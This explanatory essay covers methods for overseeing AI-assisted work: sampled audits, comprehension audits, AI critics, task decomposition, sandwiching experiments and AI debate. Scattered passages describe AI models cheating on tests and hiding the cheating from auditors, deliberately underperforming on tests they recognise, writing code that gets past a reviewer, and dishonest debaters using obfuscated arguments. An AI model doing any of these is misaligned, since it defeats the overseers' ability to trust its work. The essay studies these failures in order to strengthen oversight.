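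The shared fault is at least easier to repair. Once an auditor finds it, the developer can correct it for all forty wards at once, whereas forty human schedulers would each have to learn to avoid it.

### When does the prospect of an audit deter?

Audits can improve even the work that nobody examines, if people take more care because somebody might. Suppose an engineer can save effort worth g by approving code unread. Auditors examine a share a of all approvals and recognise an unread one with probability d, and getting caught costs the engineer L. An engineer who weighs average gains against average losses will read the code if

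a · d · L > g.

If reading the code takes two hours, and auditors examine one approval in 20 and recognise 60% of the unread ones they examine, the penalty has to be worth more than 2 / (0.05 × 0.6), or about 67 hours of the engineer's time, to make reading worthwhile. Auditors may also wrongly accuse engineers who did read the code. If this happens in 10% of audits of careful engineers, reading protects them less, and the penalty has to rise to 80 hours. Rare audits therefore need severe penalties, which are hard to justify when auditors make mistakes. People don't calculate this precisely, and the experiment by Mosier and colleagues suggests that feeling accountable can be enough to make them check more.

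Audits during training can shape an AI model's behaviour. If developers subtract points whenever an audit exposes cheating, training favours honesty only when the average penalty for cheating exceeds the points gained by it. Suppose a model earns one point for each test it passes, and passes half its tests when it works honestly but all of them when it cheats. If audits expose 3% of the cheating, the penalty must exceed 0.5/0.03, or about 17 points, before honesty scores better on average. This can work even if the model doesn't fear the penalty, because training reinforces whatever scores well. But the model would score best by cheating only in ways that auditors miss, so audits during training can also teach concealment.

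On the whole, deterrence is a better reason to audit people than to audit models. After training, an audit does not change a model unless the developer retrains or withdraws it. The prospect of an audit could influence the model only if it were motivated to avoid those outcomes, and developers have good reasons not to want a model with that motive. Kaur also cites evidence that models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognise. Auditing a random sample of real work reduces this problem, because nothing in the work shows whether an auditor will check it.

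### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. The staff responsible for a piece of research would explain it to outside experts, who would judge whether the staff understand it. These experts would work inside the company for months, with access to its code and records.

The auditors begin by picking a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes by AI agents, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as a sharp drop in review comments. They study the work before telling the people responsible.

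The auditors then call a meeting at short notice, so that staff have little time to cram. The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to ninety minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what staff understood when they approved it. Staff need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already knows. Only one person in the room needs to be able to answer each important question.

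The auditors can give three grades:

- **Pass:** the staff show adequate understanding of everything the auditors asked about.
- **Conditional pass:** there is a gap in a less critical area, which the staff must close by a deadline.
- **Failure:** there is a serious gap in something important, or a general pattern of poor understanding.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that staff have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. Individuals face no disciplinary action.

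In one invented case, a team has built software that ranks trained models and sends the best one to other teams. The team leader says the software excludes runs that stopped early. An auditor asks to see where and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. In another invented case, an engineer can't justify discarding an odd test result but can explain what was done and what remains unresolved, and the team passes. A pass doesn't guarantee that the work is correct, so a company would still have to check the work itself.

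Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory audits by auditors whom the company doesn't choose, because auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. Competition may also tempt companies to weaken the audits, which is another reason to make them mandatory. The rule against discipline is meant to keep engineers from becoming scapegoats for systems they can't control. By the inequality above, that rule means most of the deterrence has to come from the pause in releases. A pause could be costly enough to make managers insist on understanding, but it also gives them a strong reason to pressure the auditors.

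A more basic objection is that human understanding may be unnecessary if AI reviewers find faults better than people do. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has proved it adequate. This holds AI review to a higher standard than their own proposal, because they have no evidence that teams that pass an audit produce fewer faults. A better reason to keep people involved is that an AI reviewer may share the faults of the AI system that did the work.

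No company has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would have a 90% chance of including a failure if 10% of contributions deserved to fail. The company would not have to halt anything during the pilot, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of staff time. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at exposing ignorance. The company could test the auditors with a version of planted errors, by sending in a few people who had only skimmed the work and seeing whether the auditors noticed.

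### Proof drills

A proof drill tests an organisation's records rather than its understanding. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026), Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that examiners pick one recent case in which an AI system affected the outcome and give the organisation a short time, perhaps 72 hours, to produce a complete file. If a company's AI system had given a safety complaint low priority, the file would need to show:

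- what the system received and produced, what the company then did, and any changes people made, all with times
- which version of the system was running, with which instructions and settings
- which information shaped the result and where it came from
- who was responsible, what they checked, and what the company changed afterwards

If something is missing, the organisation fixes the weakness and repeats the drill.

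A failed drill is more informative than a successful one. If a quarter of an organisation's cases lacked proper records, it would still pass a single drill three times out of four. An organisation could also pass with a perfect record of a decision nobody understood, or fail even though everyone involved could explain it. But a drill requires much less expertise than a comprehension audit, so regulators could use it in hospitals, banks and other organisations where AI researchers will never spend months examining staff.

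### What auditors in Illinois will examine

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from January 1, 2028. California and New York have similar safety laws without this requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company may follow equivalent federal rules instead only if those rules also require independent audits.

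Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The auditor will examine whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

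The Act doesn't require auditors to sample a model's outputs or to test whether staff understand their work. Auditors might do either to find out whether a company had kept its promises. But if the company had planned a test as small as AdvBench, an auditor could truthfully report that it had followed its plan, even though the test would provide almost no evidence about rare catastrophes.

The fines are also small. Violations, including failing to have the audit done, carry fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Even the smallest company the Act covers takes in more than $1 million a day, so the fine alone would not deter a shortcut that brought a product to market a week earlier. The duty to publish the auditor's findings may have more effect, because customers, investors and other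 regulators will be able to read them.

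## Do AI critics and smaller subtasks help people judge work?

Auditing a sample leaves fewer rosters to check, but the nurse still has to find the faults in each one. AI systems can make that easier in two ways. In critique, a model points to possible faults and a person decides whether each one is real. In decomposition, somebody splits a question into parts that a person can answer, then combines the answers.

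### Why a named fault is easier to judge

A head nurse who checks the eleven-hour rest rule for 30 nurses over 28 days has to look at 810 pairs of consecutive days. If a model flags one nurse as finishing at 22:00 on the 9th and starting again at 07:00 on the 10th, the head nurse has to check only that pair. Omissions are also easier to confirm than to find. A head nurse can read a roster several times without thinking about newly qualified nurses, but will see the problem at once if a model flags two of them as alone on the night of the 12th.

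A confirmed fault shows that the roster is bad, but a critic's failure to find one is much weaker evidence that the roster is good. Some comments also take a lot of work to judge. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes dismissing comments from OpenAI's code reviewer and finding, after an hour of investigation, that they were right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to mark the reviewer's comments also found it hard to tell which were correct, because they didn't maintain the code.

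### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. In one example from their data, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that the story is set in a video game. People then looked for faults in summaries, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's criticisms. With the criticisms, they reported about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer.

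People who found more faults with the model's help might simply have been accepting false criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues also asked writers to hide a fault in some summaries. People found the hidden fault 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms reported with help to be valid, and 73% of those reported without it, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the others. Even with help, though, people missed more than half of the hidden faults, perhaps partly because the model's written criticisms left out some of what it had learned about faults. Those criticisms were worse than its yes-or-no ratings at separating good summaries from bad ones.

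In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. To know in advance what the bugs were, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into programs written by ChatGPT and to check that an existing critic model missed each bug at least one time in three. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For programs with bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the human ones 63% of the time.

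McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. Second readers who saw an objection from the critic substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second readers without a critic. This comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it objected to. If it objected to a quarter of all the answers, then readers who saw its objections lowered about the same share of all the ratings as readers without a critic.

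### False alarms and missed faults

An AI critic can catch more faults by making more claims, but more of those claims will be false. McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off throughout their CriticGPT project. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to delete false claims.

Trębacz proposes that a reviewer should make a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it and the expected harm from its being wrong. Suppose a comment is right with probability p, a right comment saves s minutes on average, every comment takes v minutes to check, and a wrong one does another h minutes of damage, for example because a programmer "fixes" code that was working. The comment is worth making if

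p · s > v + (1 − p) · h.

With s = 60, v = 10 and h = 20, at least 37.5% of the comments must be right for checking them to break even. If checking takes an hour, as it did for Trębacz, it breaks even only when every comment is right.

The faults an AI critic misses do harm if reviewers stop looking for faults themselves. A reviewer who catches 60% of faults alone does worse by relying entirely on a critic that catches 50%. With a critic that catches 70%, the same reviewer does better than alone, but never finds anything the critic misses.

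Recent critics have both weaknesses. *PaperCritic* (2026) tested models on research papers and found that the strongest general models usually raised the points that good reviewers had raised, but mixed them with unsupported claims. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Listing claims about a text may be a poor way to find what is missing from it. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the best system may also have made the most criticisms.

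*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On correctness, significance and evidence combined, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Issues that only the AI reviewers raised made up 26% of the total. These results show that AI systems write good criticisms, but not how much those criticisms would help an editor judge a paper.

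### Splitting a question into parts

A critic helps only if a person can understand the work well enough to judge the criticism. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification for questions that are too large for that. Their main example is a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. Learning from experience would take about ten years per design, but a planner can split the question:

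- **Usefulness:** which routes and groups does each design serve, and how often would it break down?
- **Cost:** what did similar projects cost, how does this one differ, and what would maintenance cost?
- **Risks:** what could go wrong with each design?

Training would then go roughly as follows:

1. The model's answers are useless at first, so the planner works alone on questions that are simple enough, such as what a particular tram line cost to build. The model learns to imitate the planner's answers.
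2. The planner takes a slightly harder question, such as what the first design would cost to build, and has copies of the model answer the parts. The planner combines their answers, and the model learns to give the combined answer directly.
3. The planner uses the improved model for the parts of a still harder question, such as which design is cheaper over thirty years, and so on up to the original question.

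The planner also has to decide how much money a shorter walk to the station is worth. No outside measure of a good answer exists, so the model would have to learn such value judgements from how the planner combines the parts.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a simple algorithm in place of the planner. One problem was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. To find its position after eight shuffles, the algorithm asks where it is after four, and then where four more would take it from there. The model learned almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments show that the training can work. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can split real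 questions usefully.

People can also divide a task among different kinds of expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that no single expert can do, but where each expert may be able to rule out a wrong answer. A cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't the heart. Suppose each question has five possible answers and experts rule out one of the four wrong ones at random. When an AI system answers wrongly, it will pick the excluded answer a quarter of the time. If it picks the excluded answer on 6% of all questions, it must be wrong on about 24%, so people can estimate its error rate without knowing any of the correct answers.

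### How small errors add up

In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a harder answer depends on several easier ones. Suppose a planner splits a question into three parts, then splits each part into three again, for five levels in total, producing 243 small questions. If the model answers each correctly 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the final answer is right only 9% of the time. For the final answer to be right 90% of the time, the model could miss only about one in 2,300 small questions.

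In real questions, a small mistake usually matters less. An error about maintenance costs, for example, will rarely change which transit design is better. The planner could also put each question to three copies of the model and take the majority answer. If the copies made different mistakes, this would reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.03% and make the final answer right 93% of the time. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

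Splitting a task can also hide a fault. In the 60-page police file, a witness might give one time on page 3 and another on page 57. If sixty people each read one page, none of them would see the contradiction. To find it, somebody would have to think of comparing the witness's statements, or compare all 1,770 pairs of pages.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a legal tool that reduces this problem by splitting the source into facts rather than pages. An AI system lists the facts in a witness's testimony, which averages about 3,760 lines, and links each fact to the lines that support it. A lawyer can then see which facts a summary leaves out. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the lines it cites give only the amount. Farzi and colleagues have built a prototype but have not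 reported a test with lawyers. A fact missing from the AI system's list would also be missing from the comparison.

### Using one model to help judge the next

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which models help people judge work. People first train a simple assistant with ordinary feedback. They use it to help them judge a more capable system during training, then use that system to help them judge the next.

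One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training example would take far too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar and a third describes how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and an educated person could check the result. The person judging the novel then uses this help to score it.

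The method assumes that judging work is easier than doing it, and that the list of things to judge is complete. If no assistant checks whether the plot is copied from another book, training could reward plagiarism. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose the list and another criticise it for omissions, but the systems in Litvak's test were worst at finding omissions. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether an early assistant's mistakes would grow or shrink as it helps to train later ones. If the plot assistant always overlooks unresolved storylines, for instance, the novelist will learn that it can leave them unresolved, and nobody relying on the assistant will notice.

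### Sandwiching

Researchers need to know whether such help works before they depend on it for questions that nobody can answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more capable than ordinary people at some task but less capable than experts. Ordinary people try to get good work from the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end. A method that brings non-experts close to expert level may also help people supervise systems that surpass the experts.

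Bowman and colleagues ran the first simple version in 2022, using specialist exam questions and the story questions with a five-minute limit. People could chat with a language model before answering. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
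| People with the model, answers combined by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but only four people took part in each task. Bowman and colleagues had removed a fifth participant from each task for scoring too well without help (84% and 89%) to count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could provide in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate. They still accepted some false claims that sounded confident. On exam questions where the group reported the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

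Much of the gain could come from people answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the others, for a score of 55%. The model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the model instead of guessing, they score 76%, which is 16 points more than the model alone, without ever judging whether the model was right. With a model that scores 95%, the same strategy gives 97%, only two points more than the model alone.

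In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data and found signs of this strategy, since people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They then tested 192 people on law, medicine and an invented language that few of them could have known. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People scored 55% at first and 71% after talking to it, so they would have done better by copying its answers. People trusted the model somewhat less when it was wrong, and some caught it contradicting itself. The model was already old by 2025, but a newer one that made fewer mistakes would be even harder to beat.

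### Dividing the cases between people and AI

People can still improve on an AI system's accuracy if they decide only the cases where they do better than the system. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The system judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the system scored 60.5%, and a majority vote of several people scored 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

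Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. When people saw the system's verdict and reasons, they did better where it was right but worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. When they saw only its search results and the passages it had selected, they did better where it was right and no worse where it was wrong, and their overall accuracy reached 91.3%. A critic that shows people where to look may therefore be more useful than one that also gives a verdict.

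The passages stopped helping once the participants had more practice, and seeing the system's full reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Overall accuracy was still 90.3% when unaided people judged the difficult sentences, so most of the gain came from how the work was divided.

### Automated code review at OpenAI and Anthropic

Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight in production, but automated code review looks like an exception. Trębacz reports that by November 2025 an AI system was reviewing every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and presents this as scalable oversight in practice. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the system's comments were positive. Giving the system access to all the related code, not just the changed lines, made its reviews much better.

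Developers' positive reactions show which of the reviewer's comments they found useful, but not which problems the reviewer missed, so OpenAI also tracks how many problems get through. Trębacz reports that people have started to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to release, though this was not yet a prominent problem.

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer, Claude, on past changes to its code. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's public website. All of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so this is a substantial improvement. But the figure doesn't account for false alarms, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the code that was tested, whereas Claude now writes most of the company's code. The test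 therefore shows that Claude can catch mistakes people missed, but not how many of its own mistakes it would catch.

### Do the author and the checker share blind spots?

OpenAI uses the same model to write code and to review it. If the model can't identify a certain function as unsafe, it may write code that uses the function and then approve that code. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of faults. A second reviewer that independently misses 20% would leave 4%. If it instead misses 60% of the faults the first one missed, 12% remain, and if it is identical to the first, all 20% remain.

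Different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. This is a problem for companies that hope to rely more on AI reviewers as the reviewers get better.

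Using an AI reviewer from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged which of two answers was better, models from different companies shared errors about as often as models from the same company. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong on the same cases. But an "error" in such tests is a disagreement with human ratings, and some of the shared errors may be cases where the human raters disagreed with each other. This makes the evidence weaker than evidence from questions with definite answers.

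Language models that act as judges also tend to prefer their own output, so a model may be too easy on its own work. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which an AI system found no faults in a review it had written, while a human reviewer who consulted the paper under review worried that the same review might be biased.

AI review is still useful, though shared blind spots weaken it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious faults. For models, as for people, recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. In Litvak's test, pooling different systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, so their blind spots only partly overlapped. Human reviewers seem to overlap less, since *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*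 found that AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms far more than people did.

Some blind spots are easy to remove because the checker only lacks information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which an AI judge accepted a faulty answer, but flagged it after also seeing the three passages the answer should have been based on. Running code gives a reviewer information that doesn't depend on assumptions built into the model that wrote it. Blind spots that come from training are harder to remove. Trębacz also warns that models could learn to write code that gets past the reviewer, much as training on human approval can favour the faults that people miss.

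To estimate how many such faults there are, a company can have people examine a random sample of the changes its AI reviewer approved. They should not see the reviewer's comments, which could lead them to look only where it looked.

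## Does debate between AI systems help a weaker judge?

An AI critic's objection is of little use to a person who can't tell whether it is right. But the model that did the work could reply, and the critic could respond, until they reach a point the person can judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's weakest step. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Irving and colleagues hope, training should favour honest answers. The trained model can then answer questions without a debate.

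Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One model has written a large change to a program, and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder defends the value by tracing what the function does with that input, step by step.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, in which the function calls a library, and claims that the library behaves differently.
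4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version from the one in the documentation.

A person can look up the installed version within a minute without reading the rest of the change. The answer is also indirect evidence about the rest, because a reviewer competing to win should have attacked the weakest point it could find.

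### Counting primes against an opponent

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about the number of primes in a range. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose one model, the claimant, says there are seven. It must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. The other model, the challenger, picks a half with a wrong count, and the claimant has to divide that half in the same way.

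| Range in dispute | Claimed number of primes | Claim for each half | Half that the challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The claimant must now defend the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. Wherever the claimant puts the extra prime, one of the two halves has a wrong count. If it had said six and counted honestly, the challenger would have had no false half to pick. A debate over the number of primes below a billion would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still only have to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end.

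If both debaters play as well as possible, a judge that works in polynomial time can correctly decide any question in PSPACE, the large class that interactive proofs also cover. Irving and colleagues rely on the known fact that each question in this class amounts to asking whether the first player can force a win in some game. The debaters play the game and the judge checks who won, much as an amateur can count the score after two professionals play Go.

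With two competing models, a judge can efficiently check work even when some steps consist of asking a person for a judgement, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) show in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. An interactive proof needs only one prover, but they point out that the theorem about a single prover fails for work that includes such steps.

### What the theorem assumes

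Applying the result to people and AI models requires several assumptions:

- The judge decides the final point correctly and lets it settle the debate, even if the losing side said something more impressive earlier.
- Both models find the best possible moves, however much computing this takes. If one is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute.
- Nothing important depends on chance. In a debate about a simulation with random events, a dishonest model could choose a plausible outcome for each event that together make a wildly improbable result.
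- Training leads the models to play this way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory, and the PSPACE result leaves it out.

Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people could judge debates well. They imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one model claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. If it loses that argument, it can't move its objection to another lemma, because it said this was the first mistake. The models argue until a single inference remains. It may contain terms the judge has never seen, but the judge might still be able to follow the logic. For example, if both models agree that A is the left adjoint of B and that left adjoints are unique, the judge can conclude that A is unique. But a model might also slip in a step that only looks logical. People also tend to accept bad arguments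 for things they already believe, and debate may not correct this.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several problems. For example, dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the new rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. Barnes and Christiano then found a problem they couldn't fix, which they called obfuscated arguments.

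The simplest example is a number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime but don't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest model says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both models know that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which without factoring the number. If the honest model guesses wrong, the debate continues about a range that really has no factors, and the dishonest model wins. If it guesses right, the dishonest model divides that range into ten smaller ones.

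A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano found they could construct a similar argument for every physics question they had been studying. To defend a wrong answer, a debater asserts something relevant that has about an even chance of being true, argues that the answer follows from it, and then defends the assertion in the same way. After many such steps there is a mistake somewhere, but even the debater may not know where.

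Judges can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped had about 30 statements each, even with less than half of the argument filled in. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument.

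### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid obfuscation by requiring a model to write out its whole argument, in enough detail that a person with unlimited patience could check all of it. The opposing model disputes one step, and a person judges only that step. In the 600-digit number example, the dishonest model would have to write out a separate check for every possible factor, which would take far too long. If an argument is short enough to write out, the opponent can check each line and find the mistake.

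Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly efficient debate, because it saves work for both the models and the judge. They proved that an honest model can win with little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

They also allow for disagreement between people. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study because it is badly flawed. The model predicts that 75% of people would agree with that decision. If the opponent objects, raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The proof requires that small errors in such predictions have only a small effect on the final conclusion. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures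 how sensitive the conclusion is to these errors.

That number can be very large even if it is constant. With K = 1, the protocol's constants imply about 20 million human judgements to settle one objection. The constants were presumably chosen to make the proof work rather than to save time, and a practical version would surely need fewer judgements.

The other assumptions are harder to relax. The models must be able to predict accurately how people would judge any step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some steps. There must also be a complete argument to write out. An experienced doctor may have good reasons to be 90% sure of a diagnosis but be unable to set them out in steps a layperson could check. An AI system that has learned from millions of cases could be in the same position.

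### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate, in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into parts. Another, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and labels its estimate too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part until a person can judge what remains. If the prover is right, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise, it loses points.

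In the earlier example of the ten ranges, the estimator knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false but not which, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten, when the claim is true, and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, when the claim is false. On average it gains nothing. The prover could expect to gain only if it knew where the flaw was, and then the argument would no longer be obfuscated in the way that caused the problem.

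However, an estimator can also defeat some sound arguments by expressing a little doubt about many of their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority. The chance of that is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

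Under the main theorem, an honest prover that has a stable argument and can judge every part of it correctly scores at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, where d is the number of times the debate divides a claim. If a prover is dishonest, some estimator can limit its average score to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated, and the estimator needs only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power. A true claim with no stable argument therefore loses, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as an error on the safe side.

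These guarantees could be too weak to use as they stand. With ρ = 4 and five divisions, the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/4,096 of a point on average, and random variation in training could easily hide such a small reward. Each extra part into which the prover divides a claim also multiplies the limit on the estimator's computing power by eight, so ten parts multiply it by more than a billion. Real debates may go much better than the guarantees. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail, and three of its authors later found and corrected the mistake.

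Stability fits evidence from many independent studies better than evidence with shared errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that debate has no good method for combining evidence with shared errors.

### Experiments with hidden texts

Early experiments couldn't use debaters that reasoned better than people, so researchers gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues began with pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small program that identified the digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% if the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if it didn't.

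In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Later that year, a team led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate still helped when the judge couldn't see a text, but when the judge could see everything, it did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

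Hiding a text from the judge is a poor way to simulate a gap in ability. Most adults could answer Khan's questions if they had the story in front of them, so a debater only has to show them the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence, not from better checking. The digit experiment has the same limitation, and the programs couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed. A chess beginner, by contrast, sees every piece that a grandmaster sees. Pointing at a piece may help a little, but the beginner's main difficulty is working out what happens ten moves later.

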